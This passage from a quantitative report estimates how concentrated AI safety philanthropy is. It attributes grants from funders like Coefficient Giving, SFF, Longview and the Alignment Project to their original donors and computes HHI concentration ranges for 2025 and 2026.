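| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn $10m, Moskovitz and Tuna $5m, the rest many donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Many donors |
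| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Moskovitz and Tuna, already counted under Coefficient |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | $10m | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Many donors, after subtracting the Tactical Opportunities Fund's money |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the LTFF | $1.2m | $4m | Moskovitz and Tuna 40%, the rest many donors |

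The calculation excludes the possible repeats identified in the section on double counting ($1.75m for 2025 and $16.7m for 2026). It uses the published 2022 share for the LTFF and the launch-list amounts for Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons has now decided the round's grants, so a compiler should replace those amounts with the final ones where possible. Macroscopic keeps its own row because Manifund names Macroscopic's founders but does not name a donor behind it.

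| | 2025 before | 2025 after | 2026 before | 2026 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $566m | $564m | $1,852m | $1,835m |
| Largest donor's share | 72.2% | 72.5% | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| HHI | 0.541 | 0.533 | 0.330 | 0.341 |
| Equal-sized donors with the same index | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Attribution lowered the index for 2025 and raised it for 2026. In 2025, the only known intermediary with a large donor behind it was the LTFF, which granted just $1.2m. The larger effect was splitting Longview's $60m among its clients. In 2026, Moskovitz gave through SFF and Lightcone Commons as well as Coefficient, which outweighed the splitting of larger amounts from Longview and Astralis:

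| Step in the 2026 calculation | Change in HHI |
|---|---|
| SFF's row goes to its two funders | +0.017 |
| Lightcone Commons' row goes to its funders | +0.003 |
| 40% of the former LTFF's row goes to Moskovitz and Tuna | +0.001 |
| Longview's row goes to many clients | −0.012 |
| Astralis's row goes to many donors | −0.003 |
| The rows for BlueDot, Manifund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund disappear | −0.001 |
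| Repeated money leaves the total | +0.006 |
| Net change | +0.011 |

The largest donor's share rose in both years, even though the index fell in one of them. That share reflects only what attribution adds to the largest donor, while the index also depends on how the other donors' shares change, so both numbers are worth reporting.

Among the smaller rows, the weakest assumption is that Longview's money comes from many clients. Longview says one of its funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, has more than 2,000 individual donors. But it is closing that fund, and most of the money it moves comes from major donors who use its advisory service, which starts at $1m a year. The assumption is still a good approximation if those clients are similar in size, since twenty equal clients would add only 0.0006 to the 2026 index. It fails if one client dominates or if a client already has a row elsewhere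 in the table. Leaving Longview's row whole would put the 2025 index after attribution at 0.545, slightly higher than before attribution.

### Coefficient is also an intermediary

The calculation so far credits all of Coefficient's row to Moskovitz and Tuna. This is reasonable as a first approximation, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that the couple's fortune has supplied most of the organization's $7 billion. But other donors also contribute, and their part is growing. According to Berger, Coefficient's total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, while the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled.

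Reattributing a small fraction of a very large row changes the index a lot. The couple give little outside Coefficient, so *D* is close to zero and the formula reduces to −(1 − *a*²)*m*². In 2025, *m* was 0.72. If other donors supplied 20% of Coefficient's AI safety money, *a* would be 0.8 and the change would be −0.36 × 0.72², or about −0.19, which is far larger than the change from any other attribution decision in the table.

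| Part of Coefficient's row from many other donors | Couple's share, 2025 | HHI, 2025 | Couple's share, 2026 | HHI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 0.533 | 56.4% | 0.341 |
| 10% | 65.3% | 0.433 | 51.0% | 0.282 |
| 20% | 58.1% | 0.344 | 45.5% | 0.230 |

The 20% row corresponds to other donors' share of Coefficient's 2025 giving across all causes. Their share for AI safety may be much lower, but attribution would still lower the 2026 index instead of raising it if they supplied more than about $18m (1.8%) of Coefficient's $1 billion that year.

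The common claim cannot be reliably checked for the field as a whole until Coefficient's other AI safety donors are known. It does hold for the specific links that make people suspicious, such as a familiar donor behind SFF or the LTFF. It will probably become less true of the field in the next few years. Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new philanthropy from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If that happens, a table of intermediaries will show the field becoming more concentrated as Coefficient's row grows, even though the money in that row comes from more people. The claim would not become less true if a few new donors were each large enough to dominate a row.

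### Does repeated money matter?

Manifund's table is right that repeated money makes little difference to the field's total and, if "repeated" has its ordinary meaning, to concentration. Removing all $16.7m of possible repeats from the 2026 column raises the concentration index by only 0.006, because every remaining share grows by the same 0.9%.

The editors' reassurance does not cover money that is counted only once but listed under a name other than the original donor's. If Moskovitz's $29m through SFF is separate from Coefficient's budget, it is not a repeat, and attributing it to him changes the index nearly three times as much as all the repeats do together.

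Errors in the amounts are a bigger problem for the whole field. Manifund's $250m for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and the Foundation said in June 2026 only that it was finalizing more than $130m of grants for AI resilience. Using $130m instead would raise the 2026 index before attribution from 0.330 to 0.362. That difference is about three times the net effect of attribution in the table.

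Missing rows have a similar effect. Manifund gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, although Astralis raised and spent more than $30m in its first 18 months. Adding $20m to the 2025 column, for a year at that average pace, would lower the index before attribution from 0.541 to 0.506. Someone compiling the data with limited time should therefore find the missing rows and check the largest amounts before tracing the donors behind a $1m fund.

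### Small grants to individuals and new projects

The priorities are different for small grants, where most of the known money passes through an intermediary. The average grant in the two Coefficient lists behind Manifund's 2025 figure was about $1.8m. BlueDot's average up to November 1, 2026 was about $7,200. These are the amounts that Manifund reports for three programs that mostly fund individuals and early projects:

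| | 2025 | 2026, to November 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | $0.01m | $9.14m |
| Manifund | $5.90m | $7.05m |
| LTFF | $1.16m | $1.52m |
| Total | $7.07m | $17.71m |
| HHI, crediting the intermediaries | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Manifund's row includes some larger grants, up to $500,000, so this group's boundary is rough. The table also leaves out small grants that Coefficient made directly, including its career-transition grants before September 2026.

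Counting the payments into Manifund, the LTFF and BlueDot as well as the grants out of them would add between $3.4m and $12.5m to the $17.71m granted in 2026, overstating the total by 19% to 71%. The double-counted money would be $2.77m that passed through Manifund from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, about $0.6m of the LTFF's grants that came from Open Philanthropy if the 2022 share still applied, and anywhere from none to all of BlueDot's $9.14m, depending on how much came from Coefficient. In the whole field's 2026 column, possible double counting is about 1%.

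The fall in the index from 0.72 to 0.43 looks like diversification, because a third program arrived and soon became the largest. Whether the number of donors grew depends on who paid for BlueDot's grants. Counting all unnamed donors as small gives these results for 2026:

| Source of BlueDot's grants | Moskovitz and Tuna's share of small grants | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient paid for all of them | 55% | 0.30 |
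| Coefficient paid in proportion to its part of BlueDot's $71m income, 36% | 22% | 0.05 |
| Coefficient paid for none of them | 3% | Below 0.01 |

Attribution lowers the index in all three rows, even where one couple supplied more than half of the money. The formula gives this result because the couple has no row of its own in this group before attribution, so there is little to combine with BlueDot's money, and splitting Manifund's large row among many donors has the largest effect on the index. The low values depend heavily on the assumption that the unnamed donors are small. If one person had paid for most of Manifund's or BlueDot's grants, the index could be much higher than 0.30.

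Attributing BlueDot's grants to the couple can also raise the index in one table and lower it in another. In the whole field, Coefficient's row is about 90 times as large as BlueDot's, so crediting the couple with as little as 0.6% of BlueDot's grants would raise the index. Among the three small-grant programs, the couple's only other money is the part that passed through the LTFF, so they would have to supply about 94% of BlueDot's grants for the index to rise. If Coefficient's direct grants to individuals were added to the group and matched BlueDot's in size, the threshold would fall to around 40%. A claim that attribution raises or lowers concentration is therefore incomplete without a definition of the field being measured.

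Grants from Manifund's regranting program can also be credited to the named person who chose each one. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from the program's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and paid out $2.0m of a $2.1m budget. Fourteen regrantors chose the listed grants. Summing the grants by person shows that the researcher Neel Nanda directed the largest share of the money, about 23%, and Joel Becker directed 18%. The index across the fourteen is 0.12, equivalent to about eight people with equal budgets.

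The index for original donors could be much higher or lower than the index for regrantors. If one donor paid for the whole program, it would be 1. But Manifund also seeks donors who give $50,000 or more a year from their earnings. If forty of them each gave $50,000 to fund a $2m program, the index would be 0.025.

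## Setting bounds when donors are unknown

The index of 0.533 for 2025 depends on the assumption that the unnamed donors behind Longview Philanthropy and several other funds are all small, which outsiders can't check. A compiler can instead report a range that holds no matter who the donors are.

### Where the trail stops

Many grants can be traced back only as far as a donor-advised fund. The charity that holds the account lists the grant on its own Form 990, but the form doesn't require it to say whose account the money came from.

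The recipient's tax filing seldom identifies the missing donors. US public charities report their larger donors to the IRS but may remove the names from the public copy. Private foundations have to publish their donors' names. Compilers therefore look for the recipient's name in the grant lists of charities and foundations. This misses individuals and companies that give directly, because they don't have to publish a list of their gifts.

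Advisers don't list their clients. Longview Philanthropy says its donors give through foundations, donor-advised funds and other arrangements, unless the money comes from one of Longview's own funds, so a year of its recommendations can appear under many payers' names. Longview has a report on the Frontier AI Fund's grants but offers it only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

Some pooled programs publish their backers' names without amounts. A compiler then knows who contributed but can't calculate anyone's share.

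Donors may stay unnamed for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding requests for money, so a missing name is not evidence that the donor is large or small.

### The highest and lowest possible values

The method has three steps:

1. Hold the known donors' amounts fixed.
2. For the upper bound, give all the unknown money to the largest donor who could have given it.
3. For the lower bound, spread the unknown money over so many small donors that their squared shares are close to zero.

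These are the extremes because moving money from a smaller donor to a larger one always raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If two donors have shares *a* ≥ *b* and a share *e* moves from *b* to *a*, the sum of squared shares rises by 2*e*(*a* − *b*) + 2*e*², which is positive when *e* > 0. From any division of the unknown money, a compiler can therefore keep raising the index by moving money to the largest donor until that donor has all of it. Splitting the money into smaller gifts from new donors lowers the index.

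If *k* is the largest donor's known share and *u* is the unknown share:

- lowest HHI = the sum of the known donors' squared shares
- highest HHI = lowest HHI + 2*ku* + *u*²

The term 2*ku* usually matters most, so unknown money can change the index a lot in a field where one donor is already large, but only a little in a field of small donors.

### The range for 2025

The calculation uses Manifund's 2025 figures. Besides Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, three rows have donors whose contributions that year are unpublished.

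| Funder | Amount | Original donor |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | Unknown |
| Macroscopic | $30m | Unknown |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | Unknown |
| Manifund, less $1.75m from the Tactical Opportunities Fund | $4.25m | Unknown |
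| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | Unknown |
| Total | $564m | $110m unknown, or 19.6% |

The Long-Term Future Fund is in the unknown group because its published 40% share from Open Philanthropy is for 2022. The bounds are:

| | Many small donors gave the $110m | Moskovitz and Tuna gave the $110m |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor's share | 72.5% | 92.0% |
| HHI | 0.529 | 0.851 |
| Equal-sized donors with the same index | 1.9 | 1.2 |

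The earlier estimate of 0.533 is almost at the bottom of this range because it was based on the assumption that nearly all the unnamed donors were small. Even if twenty equal donors, rather than thousands, had given the $110m, the index would be only 0.002 above the lower bound.

In these bounds, all the money in Coefficient's row still counts as the couple's. If other donors supplied a fifth of it, as they did across all of Coefficient's causes, the unknown share rises to 34% and the lower bounds fall to 58% for the couple's share and 0.340 for the index. The upper bounds stay the same, because the couple might still have given that money. Other donors' $200m was for all of Coefficient's causes, so it is very unlikely that all of it went to AI safety. If it had, the couple's share could have been as low as 37% and the index as low as 0.14.

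Errors in the unknown amounts matter less. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* put the organization's 2025 total at over $50m, and a later job posting put it at over $75m for all causes. Using $75m would lower the bottom of the couple's range from 72.5% to 70.6% and raise the top by 0.2 percentage points.

The Tactical Opportunities Fund's $15m is also an estimate. In Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund says it has raised more than $30m. Manifund estimates in its Trace database that the fund has given away $47m, but itemizes only 9% of that. Either the fund has raised much more than $30m or the estimate is too high. Halving the 2025 figure would lower the couple's highest possible share by only 0.1 percentage points.

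### Narrowing the range

Evidence is most useful if it rules out the largest donor. Learning that Moskovitz and Tuna are not Longview clients would narrow the HHI range by about half, whereas the lower bound would barely change if Longview turned out to have forty clients instead of twenty.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the couple are not Longview clients. Open Philanthropy, whose money is mostly theirs, lists general support grants to Longview of about $16.0m and $4.0m. It would be roundabout for them to pay an adviser's costs and then take its advice as clients. But the same list includes a grant to Longview for AI policy development at the OECD, so at least one payment was for a specific project, and Longview may have passed that money on. A compiler can reasonably exclude the couple from most of Longview's $60m, but should label this a judgment.

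A fund's description of its donors is useful only if it limits who they could be or how much each could have given. The Tactical Opportunities Fund calls itself a "pooled multi-donor" fund, which would be true even if one person gave nearly all the money. According to an unfinished note by Manifold Markets (2025), the people who work with the fund donate between $100,000 and $10m a year. That would exclude Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, who all give far more. But the note is weak evidence because it is marked as very out of date.

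A statement that no donor dominates, like the Astralis Foundation's, limits the largest donor's possible share once the compiler decides what "dominates" means. If it means supplying more than half, the compiler calculates the upper bound by assigning at most half of the fund's money to the largest donor and the rest to the next largest. For a fund that gave $20m, this reduces the most that Moskovitz and Tuna could have supplied from $20m to $10m.

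Knowing that Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund has about 2,000 donors doesn't narrow the range, because private clients supply most of Longview's money.

The next table gives the upper bounds under different assumptions, with all of Coefficient's row still credited to the couple. Any money no longer credited to the couple under an assumption goes to the next largest donor who could have given it, usually Tallinn.

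| Assumption | Couple's highest possible share | Highest HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 0.851 |
| The couple are not Longview clients | 81.4% | 0.691 |
| The couple are not Longview clients, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's donors each give at most $10m a year | 78.7% | 0.649 |
| Of the five unknown rows, the couple gave only to the Long-Term Future Fund | 72.7% | 0.594 |

A complete list of the couple's own gifts would show which row applies. Coefficient's database is not complete enough for this, and Moskovitz also gives outside it. Tallinn is the second-largest donor, and his list of his giving can be used in the same way.

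Recipients can also help identify donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the donor, date and amount of every donation of at least $70,000 to the research group, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026. The list names Coefficient even if the payment came from a donor-advised fund, so a compiler can identify the donor when tax filings would show only the fund. If the grantees of Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund published similar lists, the donors of much of the $110m might become known. Funders can go further and name the original donor of each grant, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

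### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK government, runs it with money from public, corporate and philanthropic backers. The government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced over £15m in July 2025. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12m and six new partners, bringing the total to £27m.

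The institute lists sixteen backers, including itself, but far fewer original donors can be identified. The institute, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency all spend British public money, so they count as one donor under the wealth test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute pays through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that is also listed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, as helping to administer OpenAI's grant, so Renaissance may have added no money of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund is also listed, but nobody has named its original donors.

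Only two cash contributions have published amounts. OpenAI gave $7.5m, or about £5.6m. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reports up to $1m from the Canadian institute, or roughly £0.5m if the figure is in Canadian dollars. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5m in cloud computing credits. Davidson describes the credits as additional to the fund, so they probably should not count toward the £27m.

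That leaves £20.9m, or 77%, without a published donor. OpenAI is the largest known donor, but its total is already public, so the upper bound can't be set by assuming it gave the rest. The British government is the natural candidate for that assumption. The announcement dates narrow the range, because if the £12m came only from the new partners, the British government could have supplied at most £14.5m of the launch money.

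| Assumption about the £20.9m | Largest donor's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Many small donors gave it | OpenAI, 21% | 0.04 |
| The British government gave it | British government, 77% | 0.64 |
| The British government gave £14.5m and one new partner gave £6.4m | British government, 54% | 0.39 |

The top row is a mathematical limit, since the British government is unlikely to have given a negligible amount to its own program. Publishing the government's contribution would narrow the range more than publishing all the smaller contributions.

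The Alignment Project is not in Manifund's main table. Adding its £27m (about $36m at the exchange rate OpenAI used) would double-count any money already in the rows for Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. A compiler also should not treat the £27m as annual funding. In February the AI Security Institute expected to open another round in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

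### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI companies. Its *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10m and names eight backers: four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. It does not list how much each backer gave.

If those eight are the only donors, the index is lowest when they all give equal shares, at 8 × 0.125² = 0.125, and highest when one gives nearly everything, at just under 1. But the forum's list of philanthropic backers begins with "such as", so there may be others and the true minimum may be lower.

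The compiler can narrow this range by using the donors' own disclosures. Tallinn publishes his giving, and private foundations such as Packard's have to list their grants, although the payments may appear under the Meridian Institute, the fund's first manager. Suppose these records showed that Tallinn and the two foundations had each given $1m of a $10m total. The other five backers would then have given $7m between them, and the highest possible index would fall by about half, to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

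### Tracing FAR.AI's backers

The research organization FAR.AI is a useful test because its backers look varied. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced funding commitments made during 2025 from "a diverse group of leading organizations" and named five principal supporters, at least three of which pass on or direct other people's money.

| Named supporter | Amount | Original donor |
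|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $28,675,000 over three years | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $200,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $719,000 | Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | Unpublished | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| AI Safety Fund | Part of more than $5m shared by 11 grantees | Its eight named backers, in unknown proportions |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University | Unpublished | Unknown |

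Longterm Wiki lists the amounts and source for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant. The Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees in December 2025. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both helped fund the AI Safety Fund, so each may have supported FAR.AI by two routes.

If FAR.AI's total was $31m and includes Coefficient's grant and Tallinn's pledge in full, $1.4m remains untraced. Crediting Coefficient's whole grant to the couple puts their share between 92.5% and 97% and the index between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.20 for five equal supporters. These amounts suggest that FAR.AI would lose nearly all of this money if the couple withdrew, although it says that diversified funding makes it more resilient.

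Tax filings would have given different names. According to Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, filings for 2022 to 2025 record $31.5m in grants to FAR.AI, including $14.6m from National Philanthropic Trust and $10.8m from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the two largest payers. These two charities, both of which hold donor-advised funds for Coefficient, account for 81% of the total. The Good Ventures Foundation, the only one of the largest payers that obviously belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna, accounts for 4%.

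Some of the $10.8m from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation could be Jaan Tallinn's, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a donor-advised fund there. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that the foundation "only makes grants in this area at our recommendation", which, taken literally, would link the whole sum to Coefficient. The compiler should match each payment to Coefficient's grant list before crediting it to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

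The filings also include $786,933 from Players Philanthropy Fund, which was FAR.AI's fiscal sponsor for most of 2022, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The payments may therefore be FAR.AI's own balance moving to its new charity, in which case the original donors are whoever funded the project before it left the sponsor.

FAR.AI also passes money on. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records a $12m grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2024 for FAR.AI's own grantmaking. A field total that includes this grant should leave out the grants FAR.AI makes with it.

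### What a published estimate should state

An estimate should include enough information for a reader who disagrees with one choice to redo the calculation. For the 2025 figures, the note could be:

- Stopping rule: the wealth test, with one entry per household.
- Netting method: all grants by the listed funders, with multi-year grants counted in full, minus the $1.75m that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund.
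- Division rule: Coefficient's grants go entirely to Moskovitz and Tuna. Pooled funds without current figures for their donors stay undivided and count as unknown.
- Unknown share: $110m of $564m, or 20%. If other donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient's grants, it is 34%.
- Range: the largest donor gave 72% to 92% of the money, and the HHI is between 0.53 and 0.85. If other donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient's grants, the lower ends are 58% and 0.34.
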